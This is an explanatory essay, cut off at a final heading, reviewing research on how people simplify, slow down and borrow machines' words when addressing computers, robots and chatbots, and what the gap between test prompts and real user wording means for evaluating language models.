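# How people change their language when they address a machine, and what this means for testing AI models

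## Listeners, registers and prompts: the background

People adjust their language to whoever is listening. A doctor describes a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague, and parents don't talk to a neighbour the way they talk to a baby. For about four decades, linguists and psychologists have studied whether people make similar adjustments when the listener is a machine.

The question matters more in practice now that people use language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text in reply to text. Developers test a model before release by giving it requests and judging its replies. Researchers write many of these requests, and sometimes other models do. After release, a great many people use the model and word their requests in their own way. If the test wording differs from theirs, and the model's behaviour depends on wording, the test can mislead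 developers about how the model will behave in use.

The belief that a machine is listening can explain only part of such a gap, because researchers who type test questions into a chatbot also know that a machine will read them. Writers' beliefs about who will read their words differ mainly when test material comes from text that people wrote for other people, such as exam papers or forum posts. Test requests may also differ from real ones because researchers usually have no problem of their own to solve and want an answer that is easy to score.

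### Registers and audience design

A register is a way of using language that goes with a situation or a kind of listener. Law and medicine each have their own register. Linguists usually describe registers by their vocabulary, though a University of Pennsylvania page on the concept proposes also counting a preference for certain sentence patterns or rhetorical devices.

Ferguson and DeBose (1977), in *Simplified registers, broken language, and pidginization*, used the term "simplified registers" for the more or less conventional varieties that a community uses with people who know less of its language than normal. Baby talk is the most familiar example. Ferguson (1977), in *Baby talk as a simplified register*, separated the processes in baby talk that simplify or clarify the language from the expressive and identifying ones.

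People may change their speech to help a listener understand or to show affection, and they can do either without the other. Uther, Knoll and Burnham (2007), in *Do you speak E-NG-L-I-SH?*, compared British English speech to infants, adult foreigners and British adults. Infants and foreigners both need help with the language, but only infants call for affection. Speakers exaggerated their vowels equally for infants and foreigners, which makes words easier to tell apart. They raised their pitch only for infants, and they sounded warmest to infants and least warm to foreigners. In an experiment by Burnham and colleagues (2002), described in Wu and Cai's *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), speakers used high pitch and a warm tone with pets but did not exaggerate their vowels. Careful articulation towards a machine therefore need not signal any feeling about it, since the speaker may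 simply expect it to have trouble understanding.

Audience design means fitting what one says to what one believes the listener can understand. According to Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, speakers draw on two kinds of evidence to do this. The first is the community the listener seems to belong to. In an experiment by Isaacs and Clark (1987), people describing postcards of New York scenes used bare place names once they believed the listener was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions otherwise. The second is experience with the particular listener. In a study by Bortfeld and Brennan (1997), native English speakers adopted a non-native partner's phrase "the chair that can go back and forth" instead of "rocking chair" when the partner showed signs of difficulty.

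A register is a set of habits that a speaker can apply to a whole class of listeners without much thought, whereas audience design depends on the speaker's judgement of what the listener can follow, which can change in mid-conversation. *Linguistic analysis of human-computer interaction* (2024), a review of research on speech to devices, asks whether people have a specific register for them, and cites evidence that speakers revise their assumptions about a device as it makes mistakes. If people adjust their language out of habit, they could continue to do so after the clumsy systems that caused the habit are gone, but if they are judging what the machine can understand, the adjustment should shrink as machines improve. Wu and Cai expect it to shrink, reasoning that people do not generally think of current language models as poor users of language.

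### Alignment and its three proposed causes

Speakers also reuse each other's words, grammar or manner of speaking, which researchers who study conversation call alignment. (AI researchers use the same word for the unrelated task of fitting an AI system's aims to human values.) If one person says "sofa" and the other, who might have said "couch", also says "sofa", the two have aligned. Branigan and colleagues apply the term strictly to what is in the speakers' minds, since two people may share a preference for "sofa" that one of them never voices. Experiments, however, have to infer this from the words people produce.

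Alignment extends well beyond vocabulary. Levelt and Kelter (1982) telephoned Dutch shopkeepers to ask when their shops closed. The shopkeepers tended to answer "At 5 o'clock" when asked the Dutch equivalent of "At what time does your shop close?" and "5 o'clock" when asked "What time does your shop close?"

Branigan and colleagues set out three possible causes.

- **Automatic priming.** Understanding a word or a sentence pattern activates it in the listener's mind, and some of the activation lingers, so the listener is more likely to use the same form next. Beliefs about the partner play no part. In favour of this account, people are rarely aware that they have aligned, and children do it even where it causes misunderstanding, for instance by using "square" for different things.
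- **The wish to be understood.** A partner who has just said "chair" evidently knows the word, so it is a safe one to use. This is audience design applied to the partner's own vocabulary.
- **The wish to be liked.** A different word may seem to correct the partner, and repetition can express fellow feeling. It can also pay. Van Baaren and colleagues (2003) found that waitresses received larger tips when they repeated customers' orders exactly than when they paraphrased them.

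The causes can operate together, and in ordinary talk between two people it is hard to tell which is at work. Studying how people talk to a machine helps separate them, because each cause leads to a different prediction. If only priming is at work, people should align as much with a partner they believe is a computer as with one they believe is a person, provided that they pay equal attention to both. If people align to be understood, they should align more with a computer, as long as they think that computers understand less. If they align to be liked, there is no reason to expect more alignment with a computer, and some reason to expect less, since few people would value a computer's good opinion above a person's. Stronger alignment with a supposed computer would therefore suggest that people align to be understood.

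### How experiments isolate belief

To test these forecasts, an experimenter has to change what people believe about their partner and keep everything else the same. The usual method is the Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the computer. Typically, the experimenter tells some participants they are working with a computer and others they are working with a person, and both groups receive the same replies.

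Identical replies matter because a partner's behaviour changes people's language whatever they believe about the partner. The partner's words prime the participant's words, and a reply that misses the point prompts a clearer second attempt. If a real computer gave shorter and odder replies than a human partner, participants would write differently to it even if they had no idea what it was. When the replies are held constant and participants are assigned to the two groups at random, a difference in language between the groups can come only from what they believe. Branigan and colleagues give this control as a reason for studying conversation with computers, because it is very difficult to control everything that might affect alignment when two people talk. However, the result concerns the kind of computer participants had in mind, and a participant in 2003 imagined a different machine from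 the one a participant would imagine today.

The reverse design presents a program as a person. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, used Cleverbot, an early chatbot. Some participants read its replies on a screen, while others sat with a person who spoke them aloud, an arrangement known as an echoborg. The experimenters told only some participants in advance that a program would generate the words. Participants who knew were less likely to try to repair misunderstandings, and so were those who read the replies on a screen. These results differ from what audience design would predict, which is extra effort towards a weak listener. People may pronounce their words carefully for a machine but still not try to clear up misunderstandings with it.

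The reverse design, in which a model is presented as a person, works only if participants believe it. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a communication game with either a human or GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. Only 12% of those paired with an ordinarily instructed GPT-5 took it for a human. When the researchers instructed the model to keep its descriptions short and use analogies, the figure rose to 59%, which was no better than guessing, while 84% of people with a human partner believed that they had one. An experimenter who told all these participants that their partner was human would be comparing two groups with mixed beliefs, and would probably underestimate the effect. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) considered passing a model off as a person but rejected the idea, partly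 because the researchers would have had to slow its replies to the speed of human typing.

The same researchers first ran a pilot study, telling 28 people that they were talking to a chatbot. One participant put up with long answers without asking for shorter ones. The researchers thought that people behaved differently than they would have with a human, so in the main study they no longer told participants what their partner was. But the pilot had no human partner for comparison, so their impression is weak evidence at best.

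Comparing real conversations with machines to real conversations between people mixes the effect of what speakers believe about their partner with the effects of everything else that differs. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) examined language learners who practised speaking with human partners and with an AI. The conversations between humans averaged 66.5 turns and those with the AI 22.2, but learners said more in each turn to the AI, 18.0 words against 12.1. Perhaps they thought that a machine needed fuller statements. But the human partners engaged in rapid back-and-forth exchange and the AI did not, and a slower rhythm would lengthen turns whatever the learners believed. Collections of everyday messages add two more differences, since the people who write to chatbots are not a random sample of those who write to friends, and they write about other things.

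A developer who wants to know how a model will behave needs to consider the total difference between test wording and real wording, whatever its cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If the wording differed only because test writers didn't believe they were addressing a machine, the developer could correct it by having them address one. That wouldn't correct differences in purpose, skill or subject.

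### Prompts, tests and real use

A prompt is the text that a language model receives and responds to. It may be one typed question or a long document with instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies, so researchers can compare models on the same material. Testers write red-team prompts to try to make a model misbehave, for example to provide dangerous instructions, so that the developer can find and fix the weakness. Deployment traffic consists of the messages that real users send to a model after its release.

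Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs developers used to train or test a system and the mix it receives in use. A language model's prompts can change in subject, as when its users change from programmers to schoolchildren, or only in wording, as when users write half-sentences with spelling mistakes instead of tidy questions. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) study one form of distribution shift, a measurable change between the user prompts in a model's fine-tuning and those it receives after release. Fine-tuning is a late stage of training on example requests and answers.

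### WildChat and the people it leaves out

Researchers need samples of deployment traffic to check whether test prompts resemble it, but the companies that hold most of this traffic seldom publish it. Much of the outside research therefore relies on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. People who agreed to have their chats collected got free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and programs. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the collection, reports more than 2.5 million turns. The records include times, approximate locations and hashed internet addresses, which stand in for user identities. A similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, covers 25 models but has less of this background information, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes.

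The way WildChat was collected shaped who is in it. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the collection's website, says the service mainly attracted developers and people connected with the IT sector. Users needed no account, and the institute warns that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a service that requires registration. Having to consent must have kept others away, especially anyone with a confidential document or a private worry that they did not want in a public dataset.

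Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured the skew by comparing a larger, later version of WildChat with conversations from a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot, in 2024. Among the least active users of each service, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, creative writing 21.6% and 3.5%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, who also wrote longer sentences than its casual users did. The larger version of WildChat also contains many non-conversational messages, which someone produced by repeatedly filling in identical templates for tasks such as translation. Most of these date from after the period covered by the original million.

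Copilot is also a skewed baseline because it was part of a search engine. Simple factual lookups made up 62.4% of its users' tasks at the start of the study period, so some of the gap reflects what people expect from a search engine. Even so, WildChat clearly has few casual users with passing questions. It also has little recent material, since the original conversations are all with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

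People in WildChat also write differently from one another. Seegmiller and Preum compared groups of its English-language opening messages on a similarity measure where a score near 0 means a large difference. Messages from earlier and later months scored 0.54 on average, and messages from different places only 0.05. A test built from one part of WildChat may therefore fit another part badly. Researchers have still used the collection to train models and build benchmarks, and Hicke and Tomlinson caution that the results may not carry over to the average chatbot user.

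## Computer talk: simpler sentences and clearer speech

In 1985 Magdalena Zoeppritz, a researcher at IBM's scientific centre in Heidelberg, noticed that people who used early language systems sometimes wrote odd sentences that seemed meant to suit a computer. These systems were rule-based, so they could handle only the words and sentence patterns their programmers had provided for. Zoeppritz supposed that users had some idea of how the system worked and worded their requests to fit it. As Lotze recounts in *Human-Machine Interaction as a Complex Socio-Linguistic Practice*, she named this way of writing "computer talk", after baby talk and foreigner talk.

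"Computer talk" now usually means a simplified register that some people use when they believe they are addressing a computer. Researchers disagree about whether it is a register and about why people use it.

### A conversation about school grades

Krause and Hitzenberger (1992) looked for computer talk in German experiments with an early system for recording school grades, and found a good deal of it. Users simplified their sentences, gave details a listener would not need, and used more code-like forms. They also left out much of what holds a human conversation together, including opening and closing phrases, courtesies, signals to the partner, and the small German particles that convey a speaker's attitude.

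*How People Talk to Computers, Robots, and Other Artificial Communication Partners* (Fischer, 2006) describes recordings with clear examples of over-specification. One person, making appointments with what seemed to be a computer, proposed "Monday, the fourth of January" and, after some unhelpful replies, began adding the year. Another told a robot to go "to the two boxes, left" and, when that did not work, asked it to turn about 30 degrees.

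In a dialogue from the school-grades experiments, which Lotze reprints, one user went further and changed the grammar. To find out how marks in German were distributed in one year group, the user first asked "Welche Deutschnote in Quarta hat wie viele Schüler?", literally "Which German mark in Quarta has how many pupils?" Few people would phrase a question that way to a teacher. It resembles a table with marks in one column and numbers of pupils in the other.

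The user then asked how many pupils were repeating one year ("Wieviele Schüler repetieren 1 Klasse?"), but the system could not interpret the question. The user tried the same question about two years, which in German requires the plural "2 Klassen", and the system returned 25. So the user repeated the original question with the plural, the equivalent of "How many pupils repeat 1 classes?", and the system returned 99.

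The last question is wrong in German, and nobody would use it to make things clearer to a person. It makes sense if the user guessed that the program recognised the word "Klassen" and would accept any number in front of it. Krause called such wording metaphorical language use, because users fitted it to their idea of what was going on inside the machine. According to Lotze, most users understood the system only partly, and some understood it much better than others.

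The belief that a computer was listening cannot have produced the wrong plural by itself, because the user started with correct grammar and abandoned it after one failure and one success. Someone talking to a person with the same gap in their German might have done the same, although few people have such a gap.

### Fischer's objection: players and non-players

Krause and Hitzenberger treated computer talk as a register with a describable set of features. Fischer, a linguist then at the University of Bremen, objected that users differ too much to be described this way. She sees the features as strategies that people choose based on what they think the machine is, and change as the conversation goes on. Her book *What Computer Talk Is and Isn't* (2006) therefore explains them through general mechanisms of conversation.

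Her evidence came mainly from Wizard of Oz studies and similar set-ups with scripted replies. In 64 German and 8 English dialogues, people spent 18 to 33 minutes trying to make appointments with a supposed speech system. It gave everyone the same sequence of replies, including many rejections and failures to understand. In another study, 21 people typed instructions to a robot that answered with either an error message or a distance in centimetres, whatever they had written. Other participants gave robots spoken directions for moving between objects on the floor, but the robots followed a fixed route.

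The appointment system began by asking users how they were. Some ignored the question and said they wanted an appointment. Fischer calls them non-players and thinks they saw the machine as a tool. Players replied that they were fine, and some asked the machine how it was. Fischer chose the name because players seemed aware of the pretence. One paused and took a breath before returning the question, and several people laughed when a robot greeted them the same way. She places the two types at opposite ends of a scale, with other users in between.

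How people opened the conversation predicted much of what they did later. In the appointment dialogues, their opening was significantly related to how they rephrased and repeated themselves and how much they over-articulated, while gender had no consistent effect. With the robots on the floor, it predicted whether people gave commands or made statements, and whether they called the robot "he" or "it".

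These results count against the idea of a single register. All the participants believed they were talking to a machine, and within each study it behaved the same way to everyone, yet they spoke to it in different ways. Their ideas about machines may not explain the differences. Sociable people might greet a robot and also chat to it more, without having thought much about what robots are. Fischer's studies also had no group that believed it was talking to a person, so they cannot show how far either type departed from ordinary conversation.

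Other contributors to Fischer's volume still treated computer talk as a register. Robert Porzel wrote that studies had clearly shown such registers to exist, with regularities that researchers could observe repeatedly. The disagreement is partly about words, since an average difference between speech to machines and speech to people can be real even if many individuals hardly show it. Fischer herself allowed for "microregisters", and Lotze notes that by 2011 she was describing speech to robots as a simplified register. But her point about variation matters for tests that imitate users' messages, because a test built around the average user could leave out both the person who types "cup" and the person who asks the robot its name.

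### Four possible reasons

People might simplify their language for a machine because they expect it to understand little. If so, they would likely be explicit and careful from the first sentence. Or they may just be saving effort, since a program won't be offended if they drop courtesies and full sentences. In that case, they would have no particular reason to be careful.

Habit is another possibility. Someone who has used search engines for years may type keywords into anything with a text box. People may also be reacting to errors, as the user of the school-grades system did. If so, their language should be fairly ordinary until something goes wrong.

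The same person can do all of these in one conversation, so the question is which of them accounts for most of the change.

### Typed messages

Early comparisons found less difference between how people address computers and how they address each other than the idea of computer talk suggests. In *Linguistic Analysis of Natural Language Communication with Computers*, Thompson had people talk face to face, type to each other from separate terminals, or type to a computer. More than 80 people produced over 80,000 words. Their sentences were very similar in length in all three settings, and they used sentence fragments in each, so fragments alone are not a sign of computer talk.

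*The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) reports that people also expect a typed interface, like a person, to follow pronouns and shortened sentences that depend on earlier turns. In a keyboard experiment, participants typed to either a simulated computer or a person. They sent the simulated computer significantly fewer acknowledgements, such as "okay". But they expected turns to connect with one another whichever partner they had, and the style of the replies shaped what they typed next.

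This fits a wish to save effort better than it fits low expectations of the machine. Someone who expected the machine to understand very little would repeat the noun instead of using "it" or "that one". An acknowledgement tells a partner that the last message got through, so people who doubt that a program can use this information have little reason to type one.

Larger differences appear when researchers compare everyday conversations. In *A comparison between human–human online conversations and human–chatbot conversations*, Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015) compared 100 exchanges with the chatbot Cleverbot with 100 instant-messaging conversations between people. People sent the chatbot twice as many messages as they sent each other, but shorter ones. *Sharing Secrets with Agents* cites the study as showing that people communicate differently when they know they are dealing with a machine.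 The design cannot really establish that, because people who open Cleverbot to see what it will say have a different purpose from people who message a friend.

Hewitt and Beaver (2020) raised this objection in *A Case Study of User Communication Styles with Customer Service Agents* and tried to remove the problem by studying a single company. Customers of a financial services firm could write to its staff or to a virtual agent, a program that identified itself as such at the outset and handled common requests such as waiving a fee. Hewitt and Beaver compared 16,794 conversations with staff and 27,674 with the program. Customers wrote an average of 14.3 words per turn to staff and 9.1 to the program, or 7.7 excluding the text of links they had clicked.

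In 8,324 of the conversations with the program, the customer moved on to a member of staff. These cases are the most useful because the same person wrote to both within a few minutes. Excluding clicked links, these customers wrote 6.2 words per turn to the program and 12.5 to the human. They also became less careful, misspelling 4.6% of their words to the human, compared with 1.6% to the program.

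The comparison is still imperfect. When customers sent staff several messages in a row, Hewitt and Beaver counted them as a single turn, which makes turns to humans look longer. Customers who switched often had to explain a difficult problem again from the beginning. The staff-only conversations date from 2017 and the others from 2020, by which time the program had taken over many of the easy requests. None of this obviously explains why customers made fewer spelling mistakes when writing to the program. If they had only been saving effort, they should have made more. They wrote briefly but carefully, as if they expected the program to have trouble with typing errors.

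Customers' grammar changed much less than the length of their messages. Hewitt and Beaver found no significant overall change in complexity, and the average clause was slightly longer with the program (5.8 words) than with staff (5.3). Average clause length may not reflect the most distinctive thing some customers did, which was to enter keywords as if the program were a search box.

Smirnova, Ilenstine and Baker (2020), in *Linguistic Simplification in Human-Computer Interaction*, studied keyword requests such as "most home runs player 1975 age". In full English, this needs a relative clause, as in "How old is the player who hit the most home runs in 1975?" The keyword version leaves the listener to work out how the words fit together. In an experiment, participants requesting information used simpler structures and fewer relative clauses with a computer than with a person, despite priming.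 Smirnova and colleagues conclude that people switch to a different type of grammar for computers, one that strings words together without building them into nested phrases.

A habit learned from search engines seems a simpler explanation for keywords. Low expectations don't explain them well, since a listener with poor comprehension would have more trouble with "most home runs player 1975 age" than with a proper question. The string suits a machine that matches words and ignores grammar. Search engines can't explain every case of simplified language, because Zoeppritz and Krause were reporting simplified sentences before most people had used a search engine. But people bring habits from other software too. One participant in Fischer's robot study began by typing the German for "help", as users of the Unix operating system would, and when that failed, entered a terse command without articles.

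Lotze connects part of the brevity of messages to machines to the economical style that people already use with each other in text messages and online chat, so it need not reflect any belief about machines. If somebody writes "running late, 10 min" to a friend and "refund status" to a chatbot, the second message may resemble a command mostly because of the medium.

These differences caused practical problems for the firm that built the virtual agent. It had trained such programs on chats between customers and staff, and was occasionally surprised by what they failed to understand when customers used them, even though the training chats came from the same company. Hewitt and Beaver recommend using more direct wording in training and adding keyword searches. Where no real chats exist, they advise giving people a piece of information to find and asking what they would type, because people asked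 to invent variations on a sample question tend to become creative and write things no customer would.

### Pronunciation, speed and loudness

People can also slow down, raise their voices and pronounce each sound more distinctly when they speak to a machine. Oviatt and colleagues (1998) found all three changes in speech to computers, and Branigan and colleagues liken them to those people make for non-native speakers. Much of the early research looked at what people did after a system had misheard them. Few of the studies included a human listener who made the same mistakes, so it was hard to tell whether people changed their speech because they were talking to a machine or because they had been misheard.

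Burnham and colleagues (2010) compared how people spoke to a computer character and to an apparent human, before and after each listener misheard a word. People drew out their sounds more for the computer and made their vowels more distinct. But after a mistake, they adjusted their speech in the same way for both listeners. They therefore seem to have made a general adjustment for the machine and a separate, ordinary one when they weren't understood.

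Cohn and Zellou found much the same with Amazon's Alexa, in *Prosodic differences in human- and Alexa-directed speech, but similar local intelligibility adjustments*. They asked 53 adults to read out sentences such as "The word is bat" to recordings of Alexa and of a woman. Each voice misheard half of the sentences. Participants spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa, and adjusted in the same way to both voices after a mistake. They were not copying Alexa, whose pitch was lower than the woman's. However, the effects were very small, with estimates of 0.03 of a syllable per second for speed and 0.03 of a semitone for pitch. (A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys.)

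In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024) used a real Amazon Echo and a live experimenter as listeners, both over a video call. The participants, 68 adults and 49 children aged 7 to 12, read out a sentence, heard what the listener had understood, and repeated the sentence. Both listeners followed the same script and misheard 4 of the 24 words, for instance by offering "pick or pig". Alexa's responses were fixed in advance, so the device didn't need to recognise any speech.

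Sentences to Alexa lasted about 10% longer than sentences to the experimenter. Average pitch was about 0.16 of a semitone higher, and most of that came from the children, whose pitch rose by roughly 0.26 of a semitone against 0.06 for the adults. (The published coefficients, 0.05 for the logarithm of duration and 0.08 for pitch, measure the distance from the average of the two listeners, so the difference between the listeners is twice as large.)

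By the same figures, a repetition after a mistake lasted about 5% longer than one after the listener had heard correctly. Whether the listener was Alexa or the experimenter affected a sentence's duration about twice as much as whether the listener had just misheard. The two affected pitch about equally. Even when Alexa had understood them, people shortened their repetitions less for Alexa than for the experimenter, which suggests that they had a lasting expectation of trouble and were not only reacting to it.

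Cohn and colleagues think the children learned this expectation because voice assistants misunderstand children more often than adults. In one earlier study, an assistant responded correctly to only half of the queries from children aged 5 to 10. This explanation is reasonable, but another study they mention complicates it. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, German children aged 5 and 6 raised their pitch and volume more for an apparent human than for a voice assistant. These children were younger than those in Cohn's study and spoke another language, which may account for the difference. Still, a higher pitch seems a much less dependable sign of speech to machines than a slower pace.

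The evidence on loudness is also mixed. Several studies have found that people speak louder to devices, including one in which participants made appointments and did a quiz with both Alexa and a person. But this may be because people often stand further from a device than from someone they are talking to. When Cohn and Zellou fixed the microphone to participants' heads and played both voices through headphones at the same volume, they found no difference in how loudly participants spoke to the two listeners. In the 2024 study, the video-call software evened out the volume, so the researchers could not measure loudness.

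*Linguistic analysis of human-computer interaction* reports an experiment in which people did speak louder to Apple's Siri than to a human, and became louder towards Siri as the session went on. Most of the differences between speech to Siri and speech to the human emerged only during the interaction. People also pronounced their vowels more distinctly after a mistake by Siri than after one by the human, but only when mistakes were rare. When both listeners misunderstood most of the time, people treated them alike. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed register that speakers switch on when they see a device. It looks more as if people already suspected that Siri would misunderstand them and took an occasional mistake as confirmation, but gave the human the benefit of the doubt until mistakes became frequent.

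People of different ages also repair misunderstandings differently. When Alexa misunderstood children aged 3 to 5 in a game, the great majority raised their voices, and about a third tried other words or another pronunciation. At a museum exhibit in Sweden, children aged 9 to 12 tended to speak louder and exaggerate their speech after a computer character's mistake, while adults tended to rephrase.

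Brennan explains that exaggerated pronunciation could make recognition errors more likely, because designers had trained speech recognisers on words spoken normally and an over-articulated command resembled those examples less. After an error, the speaker might exaggerate even more. People were using a remedy that works on human listeners, and evidently did not understand what made speech difficult for the program to recognise.

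### Expectations and better machines

People can form and keep low expectations of a machine's language ability without any evidence. Some of Fischer's participants suspected that a robot was bad at language even though it had never spoken. In another study, the robot's language abilities were very good, and communication failed because people gave the wrong sort of instructions, such as steering it step by step when it needed a destination. The participants overwhelmingly blamed their choice of words. Fischer worried that people would still expect trouble after the systems had improved, and that the conversations would be very strange. When a robot asked one participant how they were, the participant said nothing for four seconds and then told it to go forward.

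But people revise their expectations when a machine gives them reason to. When Fischer had Sony's robot dog Aibo speak in elaborate sentences, people used more relative clauses and more complex grammar than others had with a silent Aibo. Consistent use of higher-level spatial instructions was 41.2%, compared with 15.4% with the silent Aibo. People were partly reusing the robot's words and constructions, but Fischer argues that the difference also came from a higher opinion of a robot that could talk.

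People can also adjust their speech within a single conversation. In a Wizard of Oz study by Bell and colleagues (2003), which Branigan and colleagues describe, people talked to an animated character that spoke either fast or slowly, and they tended to match its speed. They sped up less for a fast character that seemed to be having trouble understanding them, and slowed down less for a slow character that was managing well.

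The evidence suggests that people start out speaking carefully to a machine because of what they expect of it. Errors then make them more careful, and smooth conversation makes them less so. Habit and the wish to save effort explain more of the brevity in typed messages. Language models rarely reply that they have not understood, so people have fewer occasions to spell things out or distort their grammar as the user of the school-grades system did. But their expectations may take longer to change, and Lotze argues that the way people address machines always lags a little behind the technology.

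Economy of effort has the opposite effect. The early systems handled omissions poorly, whereas a current model can usually make sense of three misspelled keywords. As machines improve, people may therefore take less care over their wording and write even shorter messages.

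## Adopting the machine's own words

People who talk to a machine also borrow its words. Of the three proposed causes of this alignment, only the wish to be understood predicts that people will do it more with a computer than with a person. Branigan and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Edinburgh, tested this prediction in a series of experiments in the 2000s.

### Bench or seat

The experiments used a picture game. Each participant sat at a terminal and believed that a partner was playing at a terminal in another room. On one turn the partner typed the name of an object, and the participant chose the matching picture from two on the screen. On the next turn they swapped roles. Some participants thought their partner was a person and others thought it was a computer, but a program sent both groups the same scripted words.

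In a 2004 study, researchers used a pre-test to pick objects that nearly everyone calls by one name but that have a second, acceptable name. For example, people strongly prefer "bench" to "seat" for a picture of a bench. The participant's partner sometimes used the unpopular name, and after a couple of unrelated pictures the participant had to name the same object.

A second experiment in that study gave participants a strong reason to keep their own word. They first named the bench twice, and always typed the popular name. Both times the screen showed that their partner had picked the right picture. The partner then called it a "seat". The third time participants named the bench, they switched to "seat" 67% of the time if they thought their partner was a computer, and 15% if they thought it was a person.

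Priming cannot explain this gap, because both groups had just read the same word. Nor can politeness, because people would not be more polite to a computer than to a person. The remaining explanation is that people wanted to be understood.

Another social cause, resentment at being corrected, could explain part of the gap but not all of it. After two rounds of "bench", a partner who says "seat" may seem to be correcting the participant, and people might resent this more from a person and stick to their own word. But in the first experiment, participants aligned considerably more with the supposed computer even though they hadn't named the object before the partner did.

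It is also odd that participants gave up a word that the computer had already understood twice. People don't seem to do this with other people. In *Lexical Alignment to Non-native Speakers*, Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues had native speakers of British English play a similar game. Those who got no evidence of how well their partner was doing aligned more with non-native speakers than with native ones, while those who could see their partner's performance aligned equally with both.

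Branigan and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious with computers because they cannot guess which words a computer will recognize. A foreigner who knows the English word "upholstery" almost certainly knows "chair", but a program built for bankers might recognize hundreds of financial terms and lack common nouns. Participants may instead have assumed that "seat" was the label stored in the computer and that the game accepted only certain words. In both explanations, participants acted on a belief about the machine.

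The results for grammar were more mixed. In a 2003 study, participants tended to reuse the sentence structure their partner had just used, such as "the chef handing the swimmer the jug" rather than "the chef handing the jug to the swimmer". They did this equally with both partners when their next picture needed a different verb, as priming predicts, but more with the supposed computer when it needed the same verb. Branigan and colleagues think the repeated verb made participants notice that they had a choice. Priming therefore seems to work whatever people believe about their partner, with those beliefs adding to it when people notice the choice.

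Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) reported five experiments on word choice in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* and found stronger alignment with computers than with people in both typed and spoken games. However, *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken experiments in which people aligned equally with computer and human partners, in both words and grammar. People in a preliminary study had rated a robotic voice as less competent than a more human-sounding one, but participants aligned equally with both voices. The effect of beliefs about a partner is therefore less certain in speech than in typing.

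### Expectations and error messages

If people borrow a computer's words because they doubt its abilities, they should borrow more from a computer that looks less capable. Pearson, Hu, Branigan and colleagues (2006) tested this with 20 people, who all believed they were playing the picture game with a computer. While they waited for the game to start, some saw a screen for a "Basic version" with a copyright date of 1987 and an invented magazine review praising its low price and mentioning its limited features. Others saw an "Advanced version: Professional edition" with the current year and a review that stressed its cost and sophisticated technology.

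The program then behaved identically for everyone and made no errors. Participants still rated the Advanced version as more competent, and they adopted more of the Basic version's words. Twenty people is a small sample, but the 2011 experiments also found more alignment with computers that seemed less capable. Both groups thought their partner was a machine, so the difference in their behaviour came from how capable they thought it was.

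People also adopt a program's words when nothing suggests that they need to. In experiments by Brennan (1996), which Branigan and colleagues review, participants asked a simulated computer for information from a database. Sometimes the computer used a different term for something they had just mentioned. In half of these cases, it asked whether they meant its term, and participants then tended to adopt it. When it simply used the term in its answer, they still adopted it 25% to 80% of the time, depending on the condition, and kept using it after talking about other things.

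Designers of the early rule-based systems hoped to use this habit to keep people to wordings that the programs could handle. Giving users a list of permitted phrases would have defeated the purpose of letting them type ordinary English. Zoltan-Ford (1991), in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, tested whether people would pick up a program's wording from its messages. She asked 48 adults from Baltimore businesses to manage an inventory with a program that supposedly understood English, though a hidden experimenter was interpreting their input. Half of the participants received full sentences from the program, such as "What do you need to do next?", and the other half received short ones, such as "What next?"

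Participants matched the program's length closely. They averaged 4.94 words per message when the program used full sentences (its own average was 5.1) and 3.08 when it used short ones (its average was 2.9). It made no difference whether participants typed or spoke.

They copied exact wording much less readily. Zoltan-Ford let half the participants word their requests however they liked, and only about 35% of their messages matched the program's vocabulary and phrasing. About 78% contained the program's verb, such as "enter" or "retrieve", but people put it in their own sentences. Many of those who read full sentences preferred "I would like to" over the program's "I want to", and they came no closer to its phrasing as the session went on.

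The other half received an error message whenever they departed from the program's wording. One participant typed "I wish to input a new item", was told that the program did not understand, and changed it to "I need to input an item". In this group, about 90% of first attempts at each task matched the program's wording. Each participant had an average of 10.5 messages rejected, but they still finished with a better opinion of computers than they had at the start.

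Zoltan-Ford had no group that believed it was writing to a person, so her study cannot isolate the effect of believing that one is writing to a machine. It does show how much a program's error messages can further push people to adopt its words, but users of language models rarely face that pressure.

### Less borrowing from real chatbots

Lotze compared conversations between real users and German help-desk chatbots from 2000 to 2016 with chats between people at a library information service. Alignment occurred in every chatbot conversation, but users repeated the chatbots' words and grammar about half as much, on average, as people repeated each other's. The laboratory picture game would suggest the opposite.

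These chatbots were poor at language, so users who wanted to be understood had good reason to stick to the chatbots' vocabulary. Lotze believes that some did, repeating a chatbot's word because they thought it must be in the database. She says repetition could also come from automatic priming or social motives, and accepts that researchers can only speculate about which reason applies.

The lower total may reflect how the conversations went. A user who types two keywords can't repeat much, and users have little reason to reuse the words of a chatbot that has answered the wrong question. The chatbots and the library staff also served different people with different problems. In one of Lotze's later projects, users of Amazon's Alexa aligned more than the users of these written chatbots had, but their set tasks encouraged repetition.

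Some repetitions are accidental. In one of Lotze's examples, Max, a chatbot at Bielefeld University, ended a dispute by saying "That is your opinion" in German. The user changed the subject and wrote that Stefan, one of the developers, would be a computer scientist. Lotze treats this as grammatical alignment because both sentences link two nouns with a verb like "to be". But such sentences are so common that the user might well have written one anyway.

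### A score that allows for coincidence

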